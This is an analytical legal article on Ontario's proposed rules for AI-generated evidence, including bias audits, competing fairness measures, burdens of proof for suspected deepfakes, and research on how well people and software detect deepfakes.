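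The party would not have to correct any bias that the audit found. Lindsay described the proposal as "purely for disclosure and transparency", so that the court could weigh the evidence properly.

Under this wording, an opponent could demand an audit without giving a reason, and an insurer could use that power to make a tenant's evidence too expensive to offer. It would be better to let the judge decide whether an audit is needed, and to ask the opponent for some link between the suspected bias and the disputed fact. The landlord could point to her accent, but she would have much more trouble explaining how bias might affect an automatic transcript that everyone can check against the recording.

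### What the 2026 draft leaves open

Bias had become a priority by October 2026, but Wilbur does not explain how the rule would address it. He does not list a bias audit among the things a court may require from the proponent. It is also unclear who would have to raise the issue, who would pay for any testing, and whether a finding of bias would exclude the evidence or only reduce its weight.

It is also unclear what the rule's reference to the Human Rights Code means. The Code governs how employers, landlords and businesses treat people, and has its own defences and remedies, but it does not set a standard for the accuracy of exhibits. The rule may only use the Code's list of protected characteristics, or it may require the judge to decide whether using the system would itself be unlawful, which would be a much bigger task.

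If the final text has no separate bias requirement, judges could treat bias as part of validity. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court found that the federal prison service had breached its duty to keep accurate information by using risk-assessment tools on Indigenous offenders without checking that the tools worked for that group. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists a Supreme Court decision on such tools as a "landmark validity ruling". In Wilbur's *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework* (2026), Grossman says that courts can already use the standards for scientific evidence to ask whether an acknowledged AI tool is biased.

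That approach would catch the voice-comparison program, because its results for Tamil speakers are often wrong, but it could miss the promotion program. If validity is tested by whether the program predicts whom the managers would have promoted, the program passes because its predictions accurately reproduce their prejudice.

### When measures of fairness conflict

Researchers have confirmed the subcommittee's concern about measurement. Suppose an employer dismisses a 26-year-old for padding his expenses and relies on a program that flagged his report. The program's maker tested it on 2,000 reports that auditors had checked by hand.

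| | Older workers | Younger workers |
|---|---|---|
| Reports tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Padded reports | 100 | 300 |
| Reports the program flagged | 100 | 300 |
| Share of flags that were right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of padded reports it caught | 80% | 80% |
| Honest reports it wrongly flagged | 20 of 900 (2.2%) | 60 of 700 (8.6%) |

The employer can correctly call the program fair because a flag is equally likely to be right for either group, but the worker can also correctly call it unfair because it wrongly flags honest younger workers almost four times as often.

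A formula that Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) set out in *The Possibility of Fairness* explains why. In the terms of this example:

share of honest reports wrongly flagged = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × c

Here p is the share of reports that are padded, v is the share of flags that are right, and c is the share of padded reports that the program catches. Both v and c are 80% for each group, but p is 10% for older workers and 30% for younger ones, so the wrongful flag rates are 2.2% and 8.6%. As long as the program makes some mistakes, its maker can equalize these rates only by letting v or c differ between the groups.

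The same conflict arose over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) describe the dispute in *The Pokémon Theorem*. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The program's developer replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. Other researchers then proved that if groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can both have equal error rates across groups and correspond to the same reoffending rate in each group.

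Matsui Smola and Smola go further, proving that no finite checklist of fairness tests can certify that a system is fair. If the data for two groups differ at all, a system can pass every test on the list and fail another. This definition of fairness is demanding because it counts any difference between the groups. A court needs to consider only the differences that could affect the case.

A court may also not need exact equality. Bell and colleagues found that many models can come close to equality on several measures at once if users accept a small margin of error, even when the groups differ moderately. They suggest that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in wrongful flags may be acceptable, depending on the use. The gap in the expenses example is 6.4 points, so the program would pass with a 10-point margin but fail with a 5-point one.

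It would also narrowly fail the "four-fifths rule" from American employment law. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains that this rule treats a success rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If success means not being flagged, younger workers succeed 70% of the time and older workers 90%, so the younger workers' rate is about 78% of the older workers' rate. An auditor's verdict of "fair" therefore depends heavily on the chosen test and margin. In the audits that *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes, whoever commissions the audit sets the margin. In a lawsuit, that could be the party that wants to use the evidence.

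This research supports the subcommittee's reluctance to set a pass mark, but it does not undermine the Commission's request for disclosure. The judge in the expenses case needs the figures in the table, but she does not have to declare the program fair. Which figures she should use depends on the legal issue. If the issue is whether this worker padded his report, the share of flags that were right matters most, and it is the same for both groups. If he claims that the employer's screening discriminates against honest younger workers, the rate of wrongful flags matters more.

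A rule should therefore call for error counts by group instead of a single fairness score. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* warns that one measure can hide the trade-off a user most needs to see. It cites a study in which adjusted hiring data looked equal on the usual measures but still showed a gap of about 10% on a different kind of test.

### Testing a closed commercial model

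Even when a product's training data are secret, an auditor can give it questions and study the answers. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) used this approach to test how much better GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, identified people's occupations from short biographies for one demographic group than for another.

Their method trains small stand-in models to imitate the answers received so far. One stand-in has the largest gap between the groups that is consistent with those answers, and another has the smallest. The auditor then gives the commercial model the biographies on which the two stand-ins disagree most, and repeats the process until their gaps are close. Estimating the gap to within 0.02, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of right answers above wrong ones, took about 340 queries on average. A conventional sample with balanced groups took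 1,748.

A few hundred queries cost little, so an audit need not be as expensive as the subcommittee might fear. But the real gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap. The researchers also started with about 50,000 biographies already labelled by occupation and group. The landlord has no such collection of recordings by Tamil speakers and would probably need an expert to assemble one.

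She could not detect the problem from her own result either. In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, the defendant could see his score and the answers behind it. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) point out in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that he could not tell from these whether the score reflected his own history or an effect on his whole group.

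Courts have often refused to order more access. Cen and colleagues found that courts declined to compel disclosure in 21 of 24 disputes over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA mixtures. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a visa case, the government described its software as a way of displaying information to officers. The Federal Court found the officers' working notes irrelevant, so the applicant could not investigate whether the software had shaped the decision. Cen and colleagues call the general problem a "Catch-22", because people need information about a system to justify asking for information about it.

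These cases support Lindsay's warning that, without a bias rule, litigants would have to bring motions with little knowledge of the other side's system. Ontario's draft would reduce this problem for acknowledged evidence, because the roofing company would weaken its own exhibit by refusing to provide test results.

The company would not necessarily need the source code. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another, so a maker might provide internal test results or allow supervised testing instead. For the voice match, a count of false matches by accent would be enough to reveal the problem. The maker may not have such a count. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) notes that courts often do not know how representative a company's test data are. If nobody had tested the program on Tamil speakers, the judge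 could give the match little weight without ordering an audit.

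## Deepfakes and the presumption against undisclosed AI material

Rules on disclosure and bias would do little to stop a roofing company that had cloned a landlord's voice, because the company would not volunteer the software's name or error rates. The AI subcommittee wrote a separate procedure for suspected forgeries and revised it substantially between July 2025 and October 2026. The July 2025 version allowed a judge to exclude a recording because it might be fake, but under the 2026 draft, as Lauwers summarised it, the presumption of inadmissibility applies only after a finding that AI generated the material.

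### The July 2025 test

A party could challenge the authenticity of evidence that a computer system using AI had "generated or modified". The court would then decide whether the evidence "could both reasonably be believed by the trier of fact" (the judge or jury that decides the facts) and "could reasonably be fabricated in whole or in part", in the wording quoted by the Law Commission of Ontario. If so, the court would have to exclude the evidence unless the party offering it showed, on the balance of probabilities, that its probative value exceeded its prejudicial effect.

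The condition about belief reflects how a deepfake causes harm. Daniel Capra (2024), the law professor who advises the American committee on federal evidence rules, describes a sequence in which a court finds a fake authentic under "mild standards", the jury believes it because deepfakes are hard to uncover, and the trial reaches the wrong result. A fake that nobody could believe would not mislead the jury.

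Oddly, the rule as worded would not exclude a clumsy fake, because such a fake fails the belief condition, although a judge would presumably give it no weight. The text also lets "a party" raise a challenge but does not mention the judge. In the California case *Mendones*, as Hazlett pointed out to Mach, the court itself noticed something wrong with the videos. A landlord without a lawyer might not know she could object, and the judge would then have to rely on existing powers.

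The proposal was also circular because it covered only evidence that AI had generated or modified, which is the point in dispute. On a literal reading, the landlord would have to prove that AI made the voicemail before she could argue that someone might have fabricated it. The drafters must have meant evidence that a party *alleges* AI generated or modified.

### How many genuine recordings would meet both conditions

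Nearly all recordings would meet the "could reasonably be fabricated" test if it means that current software could produce something similar. Any recording worth offering in court is believable, and Grossman and Grimm wrote in 2025 that even computer scientists find it nearly impossible to tell authentic content from fake. A challenger might not need evidence that the technology exists, since the judge in *Medow* accepted its existence without proof. The exceptions would be recordings like the footage in *Medow*, where a forger would have had to match two police cameras, and recordings that the challenger made herself.

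Suppose, for illustration, that parties offer 1,000 recordings in civil cases and 20 are fake. On the broad reading, all 20 fakes and perhaps 970 of the 980 genuine recordings would meet both conditions, so about 98% of the recordings at risk of exclusion would be genuine.

A judge could instead require something suspicious about the particular recording, such as an unexplained edit or a missing original. The conditions might then apply to 15 fakes and 100 genuine recordings. Far fewer honest parties would have to defend their evidence, but the conditions would miss five fakes, and 87% of the recordings they applied to would still be genuine. Opponents would challenge only the damaging recordings, but a genuine recording can be as damaging as a fake.

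The two conditions are a reasonable basis for asking the proponent some questions but a poor basis for excluding the evidence. The narrower reading is better, though nothing in the July 2025 text required it. The Law Commission noted that courts have long experience with the word "reasonable" but little precedent on what a party must show to establish potential fabrication.

### Value, prejudice and reliability

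Once both conditions were met, admission of the proponent's evidence depended on weighing its probative value against its prejudicial effect. The Law Commission considered this the wrong question and asked what relevance the balancing could have "if evidence could reasonably be false". Prejudice usually means that evidence may lead the court to reason badly, as the racist remark in the voicemail might. With a cloned voicemail, the court may reason soundly that the landlord should pay for work she ordered, but start from the false premise that she ordered it.

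The test derives from an American proposal. According to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, the American committee rejected a proposed rule under which a challenger would first have to show that an item was more likely than not fake, and the proponent would then have to show that its probative value outweighed its prejudicial effect. Committee members thought the challenger's initial burden was "too high". In July 2025, Ontario's subcommittee used almost the same balancing test but set a much lower initial burden for the challenger.

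Capra had also criticised the balancing, writing in a memorandum quoted in EDRM's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence* that it arguably "confuses authenticity with probative value". A court can't tell how much a recording proves until it knows whether the recording is real. If the proponent establishes that it is real, the supposed prejudice disappears, because the prejudice was the risk that it was fake.

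The balancing can be made coherent, but only by turning it into something else. Let *p* be the probability that the voicemail is real, *V* the benefit of admitting it if it is real, and *H* the harm of admitting it if it is fake. Admission does more good than harm when

*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently *p* > *H* ÷ (*V* + *H*).

A recording that would decide the case if real will usually do about as much harm if fake. If the voicemail's value if real (*V*) equals its harm if fake (*H*), the judge should admit it whenever it is more likely than not real, which is the ordinary civil test for authenticity. If *H* is three times *V*, perhaps because jurors cannot put a fake out of their minds, the voicemail would have to be at least 75% likely to be real. Judges do not put numbers on these things, but the formula shows that the July 2025 test either repeated the authenticity question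 or raised the standard of proof by an unstated amount.

The article that quotes Capra, which e-Discovery Team first published in September 2024, defends a flexible approach of this kind. It says the judge should exclude an item if its authenticity is a close question and the prejudice is great, but admit it, even if it decides the case, if the proof of authenticity and the probative value are both strong. That is sensible advice, though the result depends mostly on the proof of authenticity.

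The Law Commission wanted to keep the burden on the proponent but change what the proponent had to prove. The proponent would have to show why the evidence is "sufficiently reliable to put before the trier of fact", with any limits or caveats on its use. This test addresses the real doubt, which is about reliability. It also suits altered evidence, since a judge could admit a sharpened security video to show the colour of a car but not its licence plate.

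It fits the voicemail less well, because the landlord either left the message or did not, and a caveat cannot make a fake one partly usable. The Commission's wording also dropped "on the balance of probabilities" without setting another standard, so one judge might require only a plausible explanation of where the recording came from, while another might require proof that it was probably real. A rule requiring the proponent to show that a seriously challenged recording is more likely than not authentic would be clearer than either version.

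### Mistakes that nobody intended

The Ontario Bar Association agreed with the July 2025 proposal, which it said was meant to prevent deepfakes and other misleading AI material from being presumed authentic. But it criticized the proposal for leaving out errors that the AI itself introduces, such as hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce.

The company's automatic call summary shows the gap. If the landlord said on the phone that she would "think about" the second roof, and the software wrote that she had approved it, the summary is false, but nobody forged it. "Fabricated" ordinarily suggests intent to deceive, so the company's lawyer could argue that the word does not apply. The landlord's lawyer could reply that the software made up the approval. The disclosure proposal would have required proof that the summary was valid and reliable, but only if the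 company realised that AI had written it.

The 2026 draft partly closes this gap, perhaps by accident. Its presumption depends on whether the party disclosed the use of AI, not on whether anyone meant to deceive, so the false summary would be presumptively inadmissible, as would an accurate one.

### From a possible fake to a finding

Little is known about the version between the two. The mention of bias in the December 2025 deepfake rule puzzled Lindsay, but it may have referred to a deepfake's effect on its audience rather than to skewed training data. Lauwers warned at the June 2026 webinar that deepfakes may bias the people who see them, including members of the court.

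According to Wilbur, the presumption in the 2026 draft applies "once material is found to be undisclosed AI-generated content". The court must therefore first find that AI generated the material and that the party did not disclose this. It then presumes the material inadmissible and considers whether the proponent has overcome the presumption.

On its face, this protects genuine recordings much better than the July 2025 test did. A real voicemail might easily meet the "could reasonably be fabricated" test, but a judge should not find that AI generated it. How well the rule protects genuine recordings in practice depends on what happens when the judge is unsure.

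### Who must prove that AI made the recording

Law Times reported that Lauwers compared the "bit of a flip on onus" he described in June to a limitations case, in which the question is whether someone sued too late. In Ontario, a claimant usually has two years to sue from the day she discovered her claim. The Limitations Act, 2002 presumes that she discovered it on the day of the events unless she proves that she discovered it later.

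The comparison makes sense as a matter of fairness, because a claimant knows best when she learned of her loss, and the roofing company knows more than the landlord about how the voicemail got onto its system. But the date of the events in a limitations case is often undisputed, so it is clear when the presumption applies. In a deepfake case, the parties dispute the fact that triggers the presumption, which is whether AI made the recording. To matter, a shift in the burden has to come while the court is still deciding that question.

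That fits Wilbur's article on e-discovery, in which the company must provide evidence of authenticity once the landlord shows that the voicemail could reasonably be AI-generated. Public accounts of the draft do not settle what "provide evidence" means, and there are two possibilities:

- The company must persuade the judge that the voicemail is probably real. If the judge cannot decide, the company loses the point and the presumption applies.
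- The company must only produce some evidence of authenticity, such as the former assistant's testimony. The landlord must then persuade the judge that AI probably made the recording. If the judge cannot decide, the presumption does not apply.

Lawyers call the heavier duty a legal burden and the lighter one an evidential burden. The limitations comparison points to a legal burden, because a claimant has to prove the later date, not just suggest it. Wilbur's account of the October summary points to an evidential burden, because a judge who cannot decide whether AI made a recording has not found that it did. Lauwers also spoke in June, before he wrote that summary, and he may have deliberately qualified "flip" with "a bit of".

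The heavier duty is a serious matter for honest parties with ordinary evidence. In a proposal to the American committee, Delfino (2025) cites scholars who consider eyewitness testimony and metadata inadequate for detecting sophisticated deepfakes. A judge who agreed might not accept the assistant's testimony and the system's logs as proof that the voicemail was real, and many small businesses would have nothing else to offer. Detection software cannot yet settle the question for them either.

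If the final rule imposes the heavier duty, the landlord should have to do more to trigger it than point out that voice cloning exists. The American drafters combined a heavier duty with a threshold of this kind in a 2024 version of their rule. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2024) explained that a broad claim of "deepfake" should not impose the "time and expense" of an inquiry on the court and the proponent.

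### What could rebut the presumption

A presumption can normally be rebutted, but Wilbur does not report what a proponent would have to show. It is hard to think of anything that should be enough for a real forgery. Once a judge has found that software produced the landlord's voice, the recording proves nothing about what she said, even if the voicemail system was working and the assistant thought he recognised her. The judge could disregard the recording without a new presumption.

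The presumption therefore adds less protection against deepfakes than its prominence suggests, because the difficult part is finding that AI made the recording. It will make more difference to useful, honest material that somebody failed to label, such as the call summary or a photograph that a phone had processed.

The best rebuttal for that material would be proof that the AI did not distort the point in dispute. The company could play the original call and show that the summary matches it. Evidence that the manager did not know his phone system used AI would explain why he failed to disclose it, and might save him from a penalty, but it would not show that the summary is accurate.

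The drafters also need to decide whether a party can still use its evidence if it admits the use of AI only after someone else discovers it. Always allowing this would give parties little reason to disclose early, but never allowing it could exclude an accurate record because of a clerk's oversight. A judge could accept late disclosure where the party had nothing to gain from hiding the AI use, and order that party to pay for the delay.

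A party sometimes needs to submit a deepfake as evidence. For example, a woman who sues a former partner for posting a deepfake of her has to show the judge the video. Because she discloses that AI made it, the presumption would not apply, and requiring her to prove that the software was valid and reliable would serve no purpose.

### One voicemail under three sets of rules

The evidence would be almost the same whether the roofing company's voicemail was fake or genuine. In both versions below, the message is stored on the company's system, the office manager swears the system was working, and the former assistant recognises the landlord's voice. The landlord swears she never called. Her mobile records show no call to the company that day, and a long radio interview with her is available online.

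In the first version, the company's manager cloned her voice from the interview and played the message over a prepaid phone. In the second, the landlord ordered the work from a hotel phone and is lying to avoid the bill.

Under current law, the judge would probably admit the recording in both versions, because the assistant's evidence could support a finding that it is authentic. The landlord's denial would affect only how much weight the recording gets. A judge or jury might believe a cloned message, and the landlord would then pay for work she never ordered. The company could also use the message if it is genuine.

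Under the July 2025 test, the landlord could satisfy both conditions in either version, because the voicemail is believable and anyone with the interview and the right software could have made it. The company would then have to justify admitting it, probably with evidence from an audio examiner. If the poor line prevented the examiner from giving a firm opinion, the judge would probably exclude the message. That would keep out a forgery in the first version, but in the second it would exclude a genuine message and benefit the landlord who lied about it.

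Under the 2026 draft, the interview and the mobile records would probably be enough to make the company respond. The next step would depend on which burden the company carries.

| Rules | What a judge who cannot decide does | If the voicemail is fake | If the voicemail is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | Admits it and weighs it later | The forgery may help the company win | The company can still use it |
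| July 2025 test | Probably excludes it | The forgery fails | The landlord's lie works |
| 2026 draft, if the company must persuade the judge | Presumes it inadmissible | The forgery fails | The landlord's lie works |
| 2026 draft, if the landlord must persuade the judge | Does not apply the presumption | The forgery may help the company win | The company can still use it |

No allocation of the burden of proof gets both versions right, because the judge has the same evidence in each, but better evidence could distinguish them. The telephone carrier's records might show that the call came from a prepaid phone in one version and from a hotel in the other, and a hotel bill might place the landlord there that night. The company would need the landlord to produce the bill, and it would need to request the carrier's records before the carrier deleted them. An early deadline for challenges might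 therefore prevent more mistakes than a carefully drafted burden of proof.

The burden also matters less than it appears to from the table when a judge sits alone and the voicemail is the company's only proof. The company has to prove its claim, so if the judge is undecided about the voicemail, the company loses whether she admits it or excludes it. Exclusion matters more when there is other evidence. If the landlord had also sent a text thanking the company for "all the work", the text and the voicemail together might persuade a judge when neither would alone. The text also makes it more likely that the voicemail is real, so the judge should consider the text before deciding whether to exclude the voicemail.

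Two measures not mentioned in Wilbur's account would make the landlord's lie riskier without hurting an honest challenger. The first is to require a sworn denial from the person whose voice or image appears in the recording. An honest landlord could sign one in minutes, but a dishonest one would risk prosecution for perjury. This would not work if the challenger were an insurer or a dead landlord's estate, which could not swear to what she did. The second is to make a party that brings a baseless challenge pay the costs of answering it, which Ontario courts can already do.

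### Who should decide, and at what cost

Lauwers wants the decision made early because, as he put it at the June webinar, "you can't unring the bell" once people have seen or heard a fake. He therefore suggested that neither the trial judge nor the fact-finders should decide whether something is a deepfake, and that someone should probably screen the material first. He presented this as an argument that one could make, not as a settled plan, and Wilbur does not mention a separate decision-maker in the 2026 draft. In his 2024 interview with the Ontario Bar Association, Lauwers also predicted that the justice system would take "an enormous hit" if the public learned that a deepfake had fooled a judge.

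Ontario could have the pretrial judge rule on the recording, without needing a new tribunal. A judge who conducts a pretrial conference generally cannot preside at the trial unless the parties consent, so if the ruling went against the company, the trial judge would never hear the recording.

The expense would be harder to avoid. Suppose each side pays an audio examiner $10,000 and its lawyers $8,000 for a one-day hearing. The total of $36,000 is 12% of the roofing company's $300,000 claim, but it would be 60% of a $60,000 claim. The landlord could trigger the hearing with a short affidavit, while the company would have to spend $18,000 or give up its recording. The Law Commission warned that better-resourced parties might get evidence excluded simply because the other side could not afford to defend it.

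A separate hearing would also duplicate much of the trial. Apart from the audio analysis, whether the landlord left the message depends on whether she or the manager is telling the truth, who had a motive to lie, and what the phone records show. The trial judge would have to hear most of that again, and might believe a different witness. In a jury case, a judge who excluded the voicemail would take the central factual dispute away from the jury, while one who admitted it would still have to let the jurors decide whether it was fake.

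Under this arrangement, the trial judge would still know what the voicemail was supposed to contain, because she would already have read in the company's statement of claim that the landlord used it to order the work. She would not hear the landlord's voice, which may be the most persuasive part.

It would be cheaper for the pretrial judge to screen challenges on paper. She would read the sworn denial, the company's account of where the file came from, and a transcript of the message, and would order a full hearing only if there was a specific reason to suspect a fake and the recording could affect the result. Most unsupported bad-faith challenges would end at this stage, at the cost of two affidavits. Some fakes would also get through. If the landlord found the manager's email about cloning her voice when the trial was half over, the court would have to reopen the question after the trial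 judge had heard the recording.

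## How well deepfakes can be detected and how strongly they persuade

Paying for a second judge to screen recordings makes sense only if the trial judge could not disregard a fake she knew about, and screening achieves little if nobody can tell which recordings are fake. Experiments provide fairly good evidence that people, or at least ordinary viewers, can't disregard a known fake, but much less evidence that a court can identify one by looking, listening or running software.

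### What people do with a video they know is fake

Law Times did not name the research behind Lauwers's remark that "you can't unring the bell". The closest match is Clark and Lewandowsky's *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), which appeared five months before the webinar, but it is an inference that he was referring to this paper. The readings that the Law Society of Ontario reproduced with his April slides list no experiment on persuasion.

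In the largest of the three experiments, 275 American adults who had signed up online watched a one-minute video of John Carter, a fictional local official. In most versions, he admitted in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some viewers saw a genuine recording of an actor, and others saw a fake in which software had swapped the actor's face for another man's. Before the video, the researchers told some viewers that it had been "flagged as a deepfake", gave others only a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and told the rest nothing. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

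| Warning | Fake video: average guilt rating | Fake video: judged him guilty because of it | Genuine video: average guilt rating | Genuine video: judged him guilty because of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 86.5% | 2.18 | 89.7% |
| General reminder | 0.73 | 62.5% | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| Specific warning | 0.62 | 47.1% | 1.29 | 65.8% |

The control group's average guilt rating was −0.29, so the fake raised the rating by 2.43 points among viewers who got no warning. The specific warning removed 1.52 of those points, or about 63%. The other 0.91 points remained, although a fake confession is no evidence that Carter took a bribe.

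Some viewers may not have believed the warning, so the researchers looked separately at those who said the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, with 175 people, 52 of the 75 who received the specific warning said it was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still relied on the video to find Carter guilty. In the third experiment, 223 British adults watched a vegan influencer confess that she had eaten meat. This time AI had generated the whole fake after training on a three-minute video of an actor. Half of the 30 viewers who accepted the warning still relied on the confession.

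These figures probably overstate how irrational people are. Viewers who answered only "maybe yes" seem to count as accepting the warning, but someone unsure whether a confession is fake can sensibly give it some weight. Clark and Lewandowsky also could not rule out that viewers treated the confession as part of a made-up story, as they might in a film.

A larger study found the same pattern with an accusation instead of a confession. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, each with 1,250 British adults. All of them read about a fictional hit-and-run, and about 1,000 in each experiment then watched a video of a fake witness naming a local politician as the driver. Viewers who received a warning thought him less guilty than other viewers did, but guiltier than people who had only read the account.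 In the second experiment, a voice-over told some viewers that the witness had fraud convictions. Together, this information and the warning cut the video's effect by only about half, compared with a version that introduced her as a respected doctor and gave no warning.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike gaps in a story. If a warning removes the only suspect, they may return to him because nobody has offered another. The landlord in the roofing case should therefore challenge the voicemail and also give the court another reason why the company worked on the second building, such as a crew going to the wrong address.

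*Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reports that 204 people who watched labelled videos of President Biden later correctly recalled 93.8% of the deepfakes as fake and 84.2% of the genuine videos as genuine. The study measured memory of the labels, however, and a person can remember that a video was fake and still think worse of the speaker. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports that in one experiment, fact-checks made people less likely to believe fake political videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week. If courtroom evidence works the same way, a judge who takes a month to write her decision may be less affected than jurors who begin deliberating the afternoon they see a deepfake.

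Warnings can also make genuine evidence less persuasive. In the Carter experiment, the general reminder lowered the guilt rating for the real confession from 2.18 to 1.49, although it did not make viewers more likely to call the video fake. A landlord who really left the voicemail might therefore benefit if her lawyer merely told the jury that voice cloning exists. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings. This complicates a proposal by American experts, whose report, according to the University of Colorado Boulder, calls for special training for judges and jurors. The training would have to teach people how to assess a particular recording, because telling them that fakes are common could make them doubt genuine recordings too.

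### Whether the results apply to judges and jurors

Neither Clark and Lewandowsky nor Spearing and colleagues tested judges or mock juries. Many of their participants could have served on a jury, but they spent six to eight minutes alone at a screen, without hearing opposing lawyers or discussing the evidence. In the Carter experiments, the warning appeared to come from a social media platform. A judge's ruling after a hearing might carry more authority, and Clark and Lewandowsky suggest testing whether the source of a warning matters.

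The warnings also came before the video, whereas a court will often discover a forgery only after hearing it. Everyone in these experiments watched a person speak on video, so the results are only indirect evidence about the effect of a faked voicemail.

Older research makes it plausible that courts have the same difficulty. Clark and Lewandowsky argue that false, irrelevant or discredited information can still influence people. They cite a 2006 analysis of studies on jurors whom a judge had told to disregard inadmissible evidence, and a 2012 study of how judges respond to errors involving confessions. Neither is about deepfakes. Grossman, the Waterloo researcher, says juries are extremely vulnerable to AI-generated material and "judges aren't immune either", according to National Magazine's *AI in the courtroom*.

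The same article repeats a much larger claim by law professor Rebecca Delfino, that jurors are 650 per cent more likely to retain information if they get video along with oral testimony. Even if that figure is right, it concerns how well people remember evidence, genuine or fake, and does not show that fakes are several times more persuasive than other lies.

The research supports keeping a known fake away from a jury. It gives weaker support to having a different judge decide the question when there is no jury, because nobody has measured how much the fake would still influence a trained judge who must give written reasons.

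### How well people spot fakes

In an experiment with 1,093 people in the United Kingdom, only 21.6% could pick out the one deepfake among five videos, when guessing would have given 20% (Hedrih, 2024, *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*). People who watched only genuine videos were almost as likely to report something unusual as people whose videos included a deepfake.

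In the Carter experiment, viewers who received no warning also could not tell the fake video from the genuine recording. They rated how likely the video was to be a deepfake, again from −3 to +3, and the average was 0.27 for the fake and 0.33 for the genuine recording. The groups had fewer than 40 people each, so the small difference is not meaningful. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of research on deepfakes and persuasion, cites a study in which people detected deepfakes no better than chance and overestimated their ability to do so. A judge who feels sure that a video looks real may be overestimating their ability too.

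People may do somewhat better with voices. Spearing and colleagues cite research in which listeners identified fake speech in a standard accent about 70% of the time. Their own British participants were less suspicious of the fake witness when she had an Indian accent than a British one, perhaps because flaws are harder to hear in an unfamiliar accent. If the landlord had a Tamil accent, a judge unfamiliar with it might be easier to fool.

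Many experiments also use famous people. The clips in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) include a deepfake of Jeremy Corbyn, the former leader of Britain's Labour Party, supporting his Conservative rival Boris Johnson for prime minister. A viewer who follows politics can reject that clip without noticing anything wrong with the picture. The judge in the roofing case has never met the landlord and can't assess the voicemail this way. But the parties have months to study it, much longer than participants in an experiment get.

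More time to examine a suspected deepfake helps only if it contains flaws that can be found. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) reports that visible or audible flaws are still the main sign that AI made a video. But the National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* says the fake in *Mendones* was discovered because its technology was obsolete, and predicts that later fakes will be less obvious.

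### Why detection software does worse outside the laboratory

A detector is usually a program trained on thousands of examples labelled genuine or fake. It learns small statistical differences between them, such as skin texture that is too regular or an odd pattern in the higher frequencies of a voice, and gives each new file a score. Developers often test a detector on fakes from the same generators that made the fakes in its training data, which makes the task easier than it will be in a lawsuit.

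Phones and messaging services compress files by discarding detail that people barely notice, which removes many of the traces of AI that the detector has learned to recognize. A traditional telephone line transmits only frequencies between roughly 300 and 3,400 hertz, so a cloned voice that reaches the company's voicemail system has already lost any traces outside that range.

Editing a file can make a detector miss a fake or flag a genuine recording. Cropping a video, adding background noise, or playing a clip aloud and recording it again can hide signs of AI or introduce irregularities that the detector associates with fakes. For example, a detector might flag the roofing company manager's genuine recording because he forwarded it through an app that compressed it twice.

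A detector may miss fakes from a new generator, because they may contain traces that were not in its training examples. A forger with access to a commercial detector could also test 50 versions of the voicemail and use the one rated least likely to be fake. *Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review of detection methods, concludes that no universal detector can withstand current and future generation technology.

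Researchers have begun to build tests from material that people have circulated. One is Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes from 2024 that *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) cites in its study of real-world detection. A good score on such a collection is better evidence that a tool works in practice than a good score on the developer's own fakes. A court considering the voicemail should still ask how the tool performed on compressed telephone audio, just as the judge in the injured cyclist's case needed test results from rainy nights.

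The Canadian Judicial Council advises judges to treat a detector's result only as an aid, and it has particular doubts about high-quality video. According to Lee, it also says that a party relying on a detector should have an expert explain the tool's method and error rates.

Human examiners may improve on the results of detection software. Mondaq's *Maduro photos show the challenge of determining whether evidence is AI generated* describes a test in which software gave inconclusive results on an AI-generated image, while forensic experts working with the software reached a more confident and correct answer. But the testers knew beforehand that the image was fake, and one image is weak evidence of how often experts are right. The forensic expert Simon Lavallée says in the article on Unpublished that specialists can still spot fakes, but he expects that they will not be able to in a year.

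### What a detector's result is worth

When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it labels a recording fake. Suppose a tool correctly identifies 90% of fakes and 90% of genuine recordings, and courts run it on 1,000 recordings, 10 of which are fake. It would flag about 9 fakes and 99 genuine recordings, so about 92% of the recordings it flagged would be genuine.

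| | 20 of 1,000 are fake | 300 of 1,000 are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes the tool flags | 18 | 270 |
| Genuine items it flags | 98 | 70 |
| All flagged items | 116 | 340 |
| Share of flagged items that are fake | About 16% | About 79% |
| Fakes it misses | 2 | 30 |

The tool is equally accurate in both columns. When fakes are rare, though, a 10% error rate across the many genuine recordings produces more false alarms than there are fakes.

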